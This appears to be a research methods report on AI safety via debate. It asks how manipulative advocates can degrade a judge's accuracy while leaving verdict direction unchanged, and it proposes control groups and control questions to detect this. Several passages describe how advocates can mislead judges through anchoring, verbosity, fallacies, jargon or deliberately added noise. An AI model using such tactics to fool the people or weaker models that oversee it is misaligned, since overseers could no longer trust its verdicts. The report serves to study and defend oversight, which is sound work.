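# Measuring Harm to a Judge's Reasoning Separately from Shifts in the Verdict

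## How a judge can get worse without favouring either side

Courts and debating societies settle disputed questions by having two advocates argue opposite sides before a judge. Since 2018, researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with making AI systems reliably do what people want, have studied a version of this called AI debate. The advocates are usually AI models, and the judge is a person or a weaker model. In this report, an advocate is any person or model assigned to argue one side, and the judge is the person or model that gives the verdict.

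*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Developers train AI models partly on human ratings of their answers, and those ratings lose their value once an answer is too hard for a person to check. In a debate, two advocates each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks as the winner the one who gave the most true and useful information, and the other loses. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. One advocate says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may be able to follow these arguments without having thought of them first.

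The scheme depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game, which Irving and colleagues treat as a question for experiment. In their version, the advocates choose their own answers and may agree. Experimenters usually assign one advocate the correct answer and the other a wrong one so they can score the judge.

Debate might also help people think about values. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, present it as a way to approximate reflective equilibrium, the philosophers' term for the answers a person would give with all relevant knowledge, unlimited time to think and their biases pointed out. Someone unsure about a moral question would hear the best case for each side and the weak points in each, and then decide.

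Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which the judge hears and questions a single advocate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a worst-case stand-in for ordinary training on human ratings, where a person faces one model that may be misleading them. The consultant argued for the correct answer half the time. The questions were about science-fiction stories that the advocates could read and the judge could not. Human judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used AI advocates on the same kind of question. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy, while AI judges were right 76% of the time with debate and 54% with consultancy.

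These are good results for debate, but they provide little evidence about whether advocates damage a judge's reasoning, because the judges started with almost no ability to lose. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the judge's opening estimate was between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates, which is close to guessing. The worry is about judges who could already tell right answers from wrong ones to some degree before the advocates began.

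### The claim that equal advocates cancel out

When two equally skilled advocates oppose each other, their influence on the judge is usually expected to cancel out, leaving the verdict where the evidence would have put it. Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, derived a strong form of this result for civil trials. The jury in their model naively treats hand-picked evidence as a random sample and starts with a bias, but it still reaches the decision that full information would support, provided both litigants choose to produce evidence. Irving and colleagues likewise want advocates of roughly matched strength, since a much stronger one might tell lies that the other cannot refute. They expect an opponent to expose attempts at manipulation and win by doing so.

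In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) gave one side of a debate manipulative rhetoric, and verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards that side. If both sides used the same rhetoric, the natural guess is that the effects would cancel, leaving a net shift of about zero.

If that guess is right, we know where the average verdict lands but not how good the individual verdicts are. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) listed, among the open questions about debate, whether people can judge accurately when the advocates are better than they are at persuasion and deception. Matching the advocates to each other doesn't answer this, because both may still be more skilled than the judge. Irving and Askell suspect that debate makes judges better if they are above some threshold of ability and worse if they are below it.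 They offer this as intuition, and don't know which side of the threshold people are on.

### A model in which the pushes cancel and the noise does not

Cancellation and damage can occur together in a small model. Side A is right on half the questions and side B on the other half. The judge forms an impression $x = s + e$, where the truth signal $s$ is +1 if A is right and −1 if B is right, and $e$ is normally distributed noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The judge decides for A when $x$ is positive. The verdict is wrong only when the noise has the opposite sign to the signal and is larger, so accuracy is $\Phi(1)$, about 84%, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$.

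Now add the advocates. A's advocate shifts the impression by $+m$ on average and B's by $-m$. Each also adds independent noise of variance 1, which stands for effects that vary unpredictably from question to question and have nothing to do with the truth, such as an anecdote that happens to strike home or a technical point the judge misreads. (In one informal debate on theoretical computer science that Irving and Askell describe, the listener in the room believed the liar after misunderstanding the question, and the honest advocate never noticed.) The impression becomes

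$$x = s + m - m + e + u_A + u_B.$$

The pushes vanish however large $m$ is. The variances add up to 3, so the standard deviation is about 1.73 and accuracy falls to $\Phi(1/1.73)$, about 72%. Side A wins 72% of the questions on which it is right and 28% of those on which it is wrong, which averages to 50%. Before the advocates spoke, the figures were 84% and 16%, which also average to 50%. The judge now gets twelve more verdicts wrong in every hundred, but each side still wins half the time.

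The result depends on several assumptions, and the case for debate amounts to denying some of them. The model keeps the signal at 1, but debate is meant to raise it by bringing out facts the judge lacked. A signal of 1.73 would return the judge to 84% accuracy, and a stronger one would make the judge more accurate than with no advocates. The model also treats the two advocates' noise as independent. Good rebuttal would make it negatively correlated, because each advocate would undo the other's accidental effects. If the correlation is $\rho$, their combined noise has variance $2 + 2\rho$, which is zero when $\rho = -1$. The model also assumes that the judge cannot separate what the advocates added from the original impression. A judge who could would ignore what they added. The numbers were chosen for convenience, so the model illustrates a possibility and is not evidence that any real debate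 behaves this way.

Economists have modelled something close to it. In Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016), in *Adversarial decision-making*, two litigants offer rival interpretations of the same evidence, and the court tries to pick the more likely one. The plaintiff wins with probability

$$\frac{L_P^{\lambda}}{L_P^{\lambda} + L_D^{\lambda}},$$

where $L_P$ and $L_D$ are the likelihoods of the plaintiff's and the defendant's interpretations, and $\lambda$ measures how precisely the court perceives them. Take a plaintiff whose interpretation is four times as likely as the defendant's. A perfectly precise court always finds for the plaintiff, a court with $\lambda = 1$ does so 80% of the time, and one with $\lambda = 0$ tosses a coin whatever the evidence. If the defendant has the stronger case equally often, and by the same margin, both sides win half their cases in all three courts.

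The noise in that model comes from the court, but advocates may have a reason to add to it. Irving and colleagues point out that a player who is behind in a game of Go does well to start a risky fight, because it raises the chance of winning even though it lowers the expected score. They expect the same in debates that end in a plain win or loss, and note that misleading the judge is one way to raise the variance. In the model above, the extra noise raises the false answer's chance of winning from 16% to 28%, so its advocate gains from confusing the judge even if the confusion doesn't push the judge toward either answer.

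### Which side wins, and how well the judge decides

When exactly one of two answers is true, every wrong verdict favours the false one, so a loss of accuracy always means more wins for false answers. But the false answer belongs to A on some questions and to B on others, so the errors need not favour either side overall, and only someone with the answer key can tell which answer is false. Verdict direction means the side the verdicts favour overall, where the sides are identified by a label that needs no answer key, such as the prosecution, the first speaker or the answer "yes". Degradation means the judge becomes less able to reach verdicts that follow the truth or the quality of the arguments.

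Khan and colleagues measure both an advocate's win rate and the judge's accuracy. The win rate is how often the judge picks that advocate's answer, averaged over both assignments of sides, and it can be computed without knowing the correct answer, unlike accuracy. They compute accuracy from debates between two copies of the same model, where the averaged win rate must be 50% however well the judge performs. Persuasion research has the same limitation when it reports only average movement. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), for example, scores persuaders by the shift in mean agreement with a position, which measures direction.

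A judge can reach a wrong verdict that neither advocate argued for. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes an AI judge ruling on computer code that passed all its tests. Both advocates had described the code correctly, but the judge invented a bug and overruled them. The likely cause was an instruction to construct an independent counterexample, so this isn't a case of advocates harming the judge's reasoning.

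A judge can lean towards one side, degrade, do both, or do neither. The table shows the model's results for these four cases on 200 questions, with each side right on 100. A "lean" is a leftover push of half a unit towards A, and "degradation" is the rise in variance from 1 to 3.

| Outcome | A is right: verdicts for A / B | B is right: verdicts for A / B | Total wins for A | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
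| Neither effect | 84 / 16 | 16 / 84 | 100 | 168 |
| Lean only | 93 / 7 | 31 / 69 | 124 | 162 |
| Degradation only | 72 / 28 | 28 / 72 | 100 | 144 |
| Both | 81 / 19 | 39 / 61 | 120 | 142 |

An experimenter who records only the wins for A cannot tell the undamaged judge from the one who gets 24 fewer verdicts right. The judge with both noise and a lean even looks slightly healthier than the judge with only a lean, because noise makes the measured lean smaller. Raw accuracy is also an unreliable measure of degradation, because the lean alone reduces the number of correct verdicts by six, even though that judge can tell which side is right as well as before. This is why signal detection theory scores sensitivity (d') separately from response bias (c).

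The tally of verdicts also depends on how often each side is right. If A were right on 80% of the questions, A would win about 70% of verdicts from the undamaged judge and 63% from the degraded one. A careless reader would mistake that drop for a bias towards B, although the judge had only become noisier.

Real judges sometimes lose accuracy after hearing both sides. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked judges about little-known scientific and technological developments before and after a debate. Human judges improved from 41.3% to 57.6%. A small AI model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, about what guessing would give. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the model came to favour one speaker. Every debate ran in both speaking orders, so a judge who always chose the first speaker would also score 50%.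 The experiment also didn't test this model with consultancy, in which only one advocate argues, so we can't tell whether two advocates did more harm than one.

Averages can mislead about accuracy as well as about wins. Carro and colleagues also gave another AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4, either a true or a false background belief about each topic. Debate barely changed its overall accuracy, which went from 52.3% to 50.8%, but accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the false one. These shifts are only a few points each, but they fit the amplifier idea that debate moves a judge further towards what it already believes.

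### Why moral questions are harder

These measurements require known correct answers, and many moral questions have no agreed answer. Irving and Askell say that without a source of truth nobody can measure whether a debate reached the correct answer, and they recommend starting with questions whose answers the experimenter can verify. But people might most want help with questions that researchers can't score this way. Irving and colleagues concede that a person could accept debate as a way to tell a photograph of a cat from one of a dog and still doubt it for complex moral questions, where the judge may have to abandon a mistaken moral sentiment.

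*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) used subjective questions, in a design that ruled out evaluating the judge's accuracy. It could still compare how persuasive the advocates were, which gives information about the direction of shifts in the verdict. But a change of mind doesn't show whether the judge's reasoning got better or worse, since a judge who switches sides on a moral question may have seen a good argument or fallen for a bad one.

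Some moral questions offer a partial standard. Irving and Askell discuss an experiment in which researchers answered job advertisements with around 5,000 résumés and found that the chance of a reply depended on whether the applicant's name sounded White or African American. Nobody knows which applicants deserved a call, but most people agree that the name should not matter. If hearing two advocates argue over such résumés made a judge's decisions depend more on the name, the judge would have got worse, regardless of which applicant was the right hire.

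## Choosing the comparison groups

A judge's accuracy after a debate is hard to interpret without comparison groups. Before attributing a low score to the advocates, an experimenter needs to know how similar judges do when nobody argues, when they answer the same question twice, and when they read something equally long that argues for neither side. They also need to separate ordinary advocacy from manipulation, meaning rhetoric that influences the judge regardless of the evidence. Six conditions cover these comparisons.

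| Condition | What the judge gets | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| No discussion | The question and any shared evidence | That judges were this inaccurate to begin with |
| Second-look control | The same material again, with a request to reconsider | That answering twice changed the verdicts |
| Neutral-text control | Text as long as the debate that argues for neither side | That length, delay or tiredness did the damage |
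| Two plain advocates | A debate without manipulation | That any debate would have done the same damage |
| One manipulative advocate | A debate in which only the true side manipulates, or only the false side | That one side's manipulation explains the whole loss |
| Two manipulative advocates | A debate in which both sides manipulate | That manipulation is harmless when both sides use it |

The last two rows also provide the data to test whether two manipulative advocates do more harm than their separate effects predict (compounding).

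Answering twice can change verdicts substantially. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, had seven AI models judge whether computer programs were correct. Shu then asked each model to look again carefully, without seeing the others' views, and the share of programs on which all seven agreed rose from 43% to 84%. This increase was four-fifths as large as the one produced by a round of debate. A second look can also make verdicts worse. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), AI judges reviewed their own first answers, and scores fell for nearly every combination of model and prompt, though for some models the drop was tiny.

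An experiment needs the second-look control, a separate group of judges who simply answer twice, only if its debate judges also answer before the debate. Carro and colleagues had no such group of human judges, so part of the gain they report from debate could come from reconsidering. Their consultancy group makes this less likely, because those judges also answered twice and their accuracy went from 51% to 49%.

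The neutral-text control matters most for AI judges, because extra text can hurt a model's performance even when it contains nothing misleading. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) padded multiple-choice questions with irrelevant material to 30,000 tokens (word fragments). Llama-3.1-8B could still find all the relevant evidence in 970 of 1,000 questions, but its accuracy dropped by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when the padding was blank space. Most debates are far shorter, but *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that a few hundred irrelevant tokens could cut the length of one model's reasoning by 18%, and that long inputs reduced accuracy mainly on medium and hard problems.

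For people, the usual equivalent is a conversation about an unrelated topic. The control group in *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI dialogues about conspiracy theories, talked with the AI about the American medical system, firefighters, or cats versus dogs. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* had an AI discuss a neutral, non-political topic with its control group. The choice of topic can affect the result, so *Placebo Selection in Survey Experiments* (Porter and Velez, 2022) recommends averaging over many neutral texts unless the researcher knows exactly which side effects the text should match.

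Choosing comparison text for a debate judge involves a trade-off. Judges can easily ignore an unrelated essay, such as one about firefighters, while background on the case may contain facts that help them. A debate about a different case would best match the form of the original debate, but it would also expose the judge to advocacy, whose effect the experiment is testing. One solution is to use several kinds of text, as *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) did for maths problems. Its padding included other problems with worked solutions, problems without solutions, and news and encyclopedia prose.

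Conditions are most informative when each differs from the next in only one way. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, one AI judge saw a proposed answer alone, another also saw its author's defence, and a third saw both the defence and a critic's arguments. Removing the rebuttals from the debates made no measurable difference, so the experimenters could credit almost all of debate's benefit to the critic's opening statement.

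### An experiment with manipulative advocates

The experiment by Liu and colleagues on manipulative rhetoric includes plain debates and debates with one manipulative advocate, but none of the other four conditions. They used four short detective stories with known culprits, about a missing quarterback, necklace, briefcase and trophy. In each debate, one AI advocate accused the culprit and another accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the original puzzle most often thought guilty. Each advocate recounted favourable facts, made an accusation and then gave a rebuttal. The judges saw the debate but not the story.

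The four manipulations were:

- **Anchoring:** building later speeches around the facts stated at the start.
- **Verbosity:** using more words and an extra supporting reason.
- **Fallacies:** using faulty reasoning such as a straw man or a false dilemma.
- **Jargon:** using legal or forensic language that adds no substance.

Each of the four stories had one plain debate and 16 manipulated ones, because each of the four manipulations appeared on each side in two versions. That made 68 debates in total. Four hundred people each judged one debate. Liu and colleagues excluded two who failed a question about the story and 29 who read faster than 400 words a minute. Of the remaining 369 people, 72 had judged plain debates and 297 had judged manipulated ones.

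They estimated the effect with the model

$$\log\frac{P(A)}{1-P(A)} = \alpha + \beta X,$$

where $P(A)$ is the chance that the judge picks side A, and $X$ is +1 if A is manipulative, −1 if B is, and 0 if neither is. Side A won 66.9% of verdicts when it was the manipulative side and 49.7% when B was. Half of that gap is the 8.6-point shift towards the manipulative side, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2 points. The estimates for the separate manipulations ran from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity. None was statistically significant alone, and the data don't show that they differ.

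Two features of the design affect what the 8.6 points mean. Liu and colleagues first tried every manipulated debate on six AI models, and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulative side and none moved away. The estimate therefore applies to manipulations that had already worked on a model. The screening also removed debates that moved models in opposite directions, which are the ones most likely to add noise to verdicts. In addition, the opponent's speeches stayed the same whether or not the first advocate used manipulation, so the opponent had no chance to expose it.

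The judges were poor at spotting manipulation. They reported noticing biased arguing in 55% of manipulated debates, but also in 49% of plain ones. Only 30% of those who saw a manipulated debate could name the manipulative side, and only 11% could name the type of manipulation. Judges who correctly named the manipulative side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. This is weak evidence that recognising manipulation protects a judge, because judges answered these questions after giving their verdict, and people may be readier to call a side biased once they have decided against it. Those who named the manipulative side were also hardly more accurate about the culprit than the others (52% against 51%).

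The judges' confidence was no better a guide. Those who rated it 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. Each extra point of confidence went with 19% higher odds of having chosen the manipulative side, although that result was only just significant (p = .048).

### Why equal accuracy doesn't show that judges were unharmed

The 8.6-point shift measures verdict direction, but accuracy can be calculated from the same paper's appendix tables. In plain debates, judges were right in 75% of the 32 cases where the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 32% of the 40 where it spoke second. That is 24 + 13 = 37 correct verdicts out of 72, or 51.4%. In manipulated debates, 54.3% of the 164 judges who noticed bias were right, as were 48.1% of the other 133. That is 89 + 64 = 153 out of 297, or 51.5%.

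The manipulation left overall accuracy unchanged, but the judges were already close to chance. Replacing every verdict with a coin toss would have lowered the score by only 1.4 points. The plain group is also small. If every verdict counts as independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −13 to +13 points, which is wide enough to include a serious loss.

Average accuracy is even less informative when only one advocate in each debate is manipulative. A push towards that advocate's side raises accuracy when the side is right and lowers it when the side is wrong. Liu and colleagues made each side manipulative equally often, so the gains and losses roughly cancel. Their experiment also can't show what happens to a judge who faces two manipulative advocates, because no debate had two.

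Manipulation may still have affected the judges. They picked the first speaker in 51 of the 72 plain debates (71%) and 173 of the 297 manipulated ones (58%). When the culprit's accuser spoke first, accuracy was 75% in plain debates and 60% in manipulated ones. When the accuser spoke second, accuracy was 32% and 43%. Both figures moved towards 50%, as they would if manipulation had made the verdicts more random, and the two changes cancel in the average. However, a weaker preference for the first speaker would look the same, and the plain figures come from only four debates. This is weak evidence of degradation, but it is a reason to run a better experiment.

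### Balancing truth, side and speaking order

Across all 369 verdicts, judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. A difference this large can create a false result if speaking order isn't balanced across the comparison groups. For example, if the true side opened three-quarters of the plain debates but only a quarter of the manipulated ones, accuracy at these rates would be 57.5% in the plain debates and 46.5% in the manipulated ones. Accuracy would be 11 points lower in the manipulated debates even if manipulation had no effect.

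The experiment doesn't show that speaking order caused the gap, because the same side spoke first in every debate about a given story. The culprit's accuser opened in the quarterback and necklace stories, and the innocent suspect's accuser opened in the briefcase and trophy stories, so comparing orders also means comparing stories. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% for the quarterback, 66% for the necklace, 29% for the briefcase and 51% for the trophy. The briefcase and trophy stories may have been harder for people, although the six AI models used in screening did better on them, with 8 correct verdicts out of 12 on the plain debates, compared with 5 out of 12 for the other two stories.

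A balanced experiment runs each question in both orders. It also varies which answer is labeled A, since some judges may prefer the answer with that label. The table below assigns 640 judges to 40 questions, with 16 judges per question. Each of the 16 gets a different combination of label, order and manipulation, and each judge sees one debate.

| Who manipulates | True side is A, speaks first | True side is A, speaks second | True side is B, speaks first | True side is B, speaks second | Total |
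|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 160 |
| True side only | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 160 |
| False side only | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 160 |
| Both sides | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 160 |
| Total | 160 | 160 | 160 | 160 | 640 |

Every cell contains all 40 questions once, so no condition gets easier questions than another. In each row, A is right in 80 debates and B is right in the other 80, and A speaks first in 40 of each. A judge's preference for A or for the first speaker can still lower accuracy, but the allocation doesn't give either preference more influence in one row than in another.

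The no-discussion and neutral-text groups have no speakers to balance. Each group needs 160 judges, four per question. For each question, the true answer is labelled A for two judges and B for the other two. Assuming independent verdicts, if manipulation by both sides lowered accuracy from 84% to 72%, a comparison of two groups of 160 would detect the loss about three times in four. Detecting a smaller loss would require more judges, and preferably more questions.

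How easily an experimenter can reverse the speaking order depends on the debate format. Carro and colleagues had both advocates write at the same time in each round, so they could swap the speeches afterwards and get two versions of every debate. When the second speaker replies to the first within a round, a swap would put the reply before the speech it answers, so the experimenter has to generate a new debate with the other side opening. Carro and colleagues avoided that format because earlier work had found that it can bias a judge towards the second speaker. But Liu and colleagues found an advantage for the first speaker, so it would be risky to assume the direction of the bias and correct for it.

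If the advocates are people, they also need to take turns on the true and false sides. Otherwise the better debaters may defend the truth more often in one condition than in another. Carro and colleagues avoided this problem by using copies of one model for both sides.

### Separate groups or the same judges twice

The allocation above uses each judge once. Reusing judges requires fewer of them and removes differences in ability, because each person is compared with themselves. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people completed an average of 6.6 consultancies and 8.8 debates, each lasting about 11 minutes. However, the first debate can change how a judge handles the second, an effect called carryover.

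Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, work out what carryover does to the estimate. Suppose half the judges see a manipulated debate and then a plain one, while the other half see them in reverse. In the first round, the difference between the groups is $\tau$, the effect of manipulation. In the second round it is $\tau + \delta$, where $\delta$ is the average carryover from a plain debate minus the average carryover from a manipulated one. Averaging the rounds gives

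$$\tau + \frac{\delta}{2}.$$

The average is right only if both kinds of debate have the same carryover. Suppose manipulation lowers a judge's accuracy by 10 points at once and by 5 points in the next debate, while a plain debate has no carryover. Then $\tau = -10$ and $\delta = +5$, and the average is −7.5. The design understates the harm because some of it carries into the next debate, and lasting harm is especially important to detect.

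Checking for carryover first is unreliable. Liu and Zhang show that under mild conditions the check has less statistical power than the test for the effect. When they added an artificial carryover gap of 0.20 points to real survey answers on a three-point scale, the check missed it. They still favour repeated testing, which cut the standard error in that survey from 0.070 to 0.033. They advise researchers to argue on substantive grounds that carryover is equal, and to report how large a carryover gap would overturn the conclusion.

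Survey evidence suggests that measuring the same people's opinions repeatedly distorts results only a little. *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias* found little or no bias from repeated measurement across six studies. *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research* tested 13,163 US adults and found that repeated measurement consistently made effects slightly smaller. *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments* found signs that it makes effects larger, perhaps because people welcome a chance to revise their answers. But none of this shows how long a loss of judgement lasts after a manipulative debate, so separate groups are safer for the main comparison. An experimenter who reuses judges can still analyse the first round alone as a valid experiment with separate groups.

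### AI judges

AI judges can take part in every condition without carryover if the experimenter starts a fresh context for each verdict. If several debates share one conversation, earlier debates can affect later verdicts. *Reasoning Shift* found that models reasoned less as the chat history grew, even without manipulation. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends recording each response as one answer to one item in one independent session.

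A fresh context doesn't make repeated answers to the same question independent. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked seven models to judge each item ten times. On the half of their test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation $\rho$ between two ratings of the same item was between 0.50 and 0.93. The number of independent ratings that $N$ repeats are worth is

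$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}.$$

Ten ratings therefore carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Adding more repeats hardly helps, because $N_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed $1/\rho$, which is 2 when $\rho$ is 0.5. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found similar correlations, from 0.59 to 0.95, on a coding test.

For a fixed number of verdicts, adding questions provides more information than collecting more verdicts on each question. If the correlation between verdicts on the same question is $\rho = 0.7$, a thousand verdicts split evenly over 50 questions provide as much information as about 70 independent verdicts. Split evenly over 500 questions, they provide as much as about 588.

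The unit of analysis should be the question. For each question, the experimenter calculates the difference between the shares of correct verdicts in the plain and manipulated conditions. The average of these differences estimates the effect, and their spread across questions gives its standard error. *GYROval* (2026) traces the rule of analysing question-level averages to work by Miller on AI evaluations. Counting every repeat as a separate observation can make standard errors too small by a factor of three or more, according to *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*.

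Questions can be related too, for example when several concern the same document. *JudgeSense* (2026), a test of AI judges, reached the same conclusions after regrouping its items by source, but an earlier version of that analysis missed the shared sources in two of its four tasks. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) warns that the usual corrections for related questions understate the uncertainty when there are few sources, and *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50 groups.

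The four detective stories are far fewer than that. Because each story appeared with manipulation on either side, differences in difficulty between stories can't by themselves explain the 8.6-point shift. But recruiting more judges for the same four stories would provide little evidence about whether the shift would appear in a fifth story.

AI judges sometimes give answers that the experimenter's software can't read, and these missing verdicts can also unbalance the comparison. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* compared formats only on questions that had valid results in every format. This keeps the comparison fair, but the remaining questions may be easier than the full set, as happened when Shu lost contested items far more often than other items. The experimenter should report how many verdicts were missing in each condition and how accurate judges were on those questions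 before the debate.

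## Writing control questions with known answers

Comparison groups can show that judges do worse after a manipulated debate than after a plain one, and control questions help show what went wrong. A judge may have lost track of the debate, become careless, picked up a false idea about the subject, or started to assume that one of the advocates must be right. Detecting each problem requires a different kind of question.

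Suppose two advocates argue over whether faulty wiring or a storage battery started a warehouse fire.

| Kind of question | Example | What a fall in accuracy suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Which advocate said the alarm sounded before the lights failed? | The judge lost track of what the advocates said |
| Unrelated reasoning | All the red boxes are heavy, and some heavy boxes are full. Does it follow that some red boxes are full? (No.) | The judge is tired, distracted or less careful in general |
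| Same field, not argued | A circuit breaker tripped during a different fire. Does that prove the wiring started it? (No, because fire can damage wiring.) | The judge took a false fact or a bad rule from the debate |
| Neither advocate right | The same debate about wiring and batteries, when a heater started the fire | The judge assumes that one of the advocates must be right |

The results are easier to interpret together. If judges remember the debate well but do worse on questions about other fires, inattention is an unlikely cause. If they do worse on everything, including the boxes, tiredness is more plausible than a false belief about wiring.

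Each kind of control question also has limits. Judges who heard no debate can't answer comprehension questions about it, so the experimenter can only use those questions to compare one debate with another, and both debates must contain the tested facts. A steady score on unrelated reasoning questions doesn't rule out harm limited to the subject of the debate. Scores on questions from the same field as the debate may rise because the advocates taught the judge something true, which could hide harm. A judge who rejects every advocate would be correct in every debate where neither advocate is right, so the experimenter has to mix those debates with ones where an advocate is right, and allow the answer "neither" in all of them.

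Many online studies include only attention checks, which are much easier. *Tapped out or barely tapped?*, a study of paid online participants, used the statement "I am not reading the questions in this survey" as a check, since an attentive person should strongly disagree with it. Such checks can identify people who aren't reading, but someone can pass them and still be unable to weigh evidence. Nearly all the judges in the experiment by Liu and colleagues passed a question about the story, yet they named the right culprit only about half the time.

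### Debates in which both advocates are wrong

In *Inference-time Generative Debates on Coding and Reasoning Tasks for Scalable Oversight* (February 2026), Elasky and Nakasako had two AI models each write a computer program and defend it before a weaker AI judge, which could accept both programs, one or neither. Automatic tests of the programs supplied the right answer.

With GPT-5-mini as the advocates, a GPT-5-nano judge accepted 90% of wrong programs after a debate. It accepted 39% after consultancy, in which each advocate defended its own program without answering the other, and 30% when it saw the programs with no arguments. When both programs were wrong, the judge was right 11% of the time after debate and 62% after consultancy.

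Overall accuracy could easily hide this problem. Both programs were right in 82% of rounds, so a judge who accepted everything would have been right at least that often. Elasky and Nakasako also compared verdicts on the same questions with and without the arguments. Consultancy changed 4.6% of verdicts and debate changed 21%. About three-quarters of the changes after debate made the verdict worse, or 16% of all verdicts. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that a judge who sees two confident advocates answer each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right.

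Three months later, the same researchers and a colleague reported much better results in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. Debate beat consultancy in three of five pairings of advocates and judges, by 14 to 16 points of macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to verdicts on right and wrong answers. In those three pairings, judges also accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often after debate. Debate made no detectable difference in the other two.

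The May experiments used different models and harder tasks than those in February. Instead of two rival answers from two authors, the judge assessed a single answer with help from a critic, which was free to agree with that answer. The critic helped only when it was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. In each of the five pairings, either both conditions held or neither did. In one pairing where the critic didn't help, transcript reviewers found that the judge did its own checking in 67–82% of correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one.

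*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also offers a different explanation for the 90% figure, that many of the February questions were faulty. A review of the 1,140 tasks in the original coding benchmark found problems with 646 of them. One task asked for a series of every day from a start date to an end date, inclusive. From 1 to 10 January that is ten days, but the test required nine. Both advocates' programs produced ten and the judge accepted them, but they failed the test, so the scoring counted a correct verdict as a mistake.

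Faulty tests can't be the whole explanation. The same tests scored the verdicts the judge gave without arguments, when it accepted only 30% of the programs marked wrong, so the debates must have changed what it accepted. They may have led it to accept bad programs, or helped it recognise good programs that the tests wrongly failed. Rescoring the February verdicts with corrected tests would help separate these possibilities. Some evidence of harm also comes from outside the coding tasks. With two rival answers, debate was significantly less accurate than consultancy in six of eight comparisons. Only four of the eight used code, so at least two of the six came from ARC-AGI, a set of visual logic puzzles that has no such tests.

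The 90% figure is therefore weak evidence about how much debate harms a judge, but debates in which both sides are wrong are still a useful test. Before running these debates, the experimenter should have at least two people answer each question independently and drop any question with two reasonable readings.

### Planted threats and planted errors

Many airports use control questions to test their baggage screeners during ordinary work. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, and records whether the screener flags it. Screeners caught 88% of these planted threats at the airport studied in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022).

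Scores on planted threats predict how well screeners find real prohibited items. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, 2025) analysed 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items in their bags, and screeners caught 79% of these. A screener who scored one standard deviation higher on planted threats had nearly 50% higher odds of catching a real item. However, screeners caught a larger share of planted threats than of real items, so scores on planted threats were better for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real items they would catch.

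Telling individual screeners apart took many planted threats. Reliability is the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences in ability. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is a common minimum, and that reliability followed the Spearman–Brown formula. If a test has reliability $r$, a test $k$ times as long has reliability

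$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

With ten questions instead of 100, $k$ is 0.1 and reliability falls to about 0.19. If judges vary as much as screeners do, ten control questions give little information about which judges got worse, but they can still show that a group got worse on average.

The airport scores also leave out false alarms. A screener who flagged every bag would catch every planted threat, so a high score could reflect either sensitivity (d') or a readiness to raise the alarm. An experimenter avoids this problem by including both true and false claims in the control questions.

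Medical journals have tested peer reviewers in a similar way. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a trial in which 607 *BMJ* reviewers received three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors inserted. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

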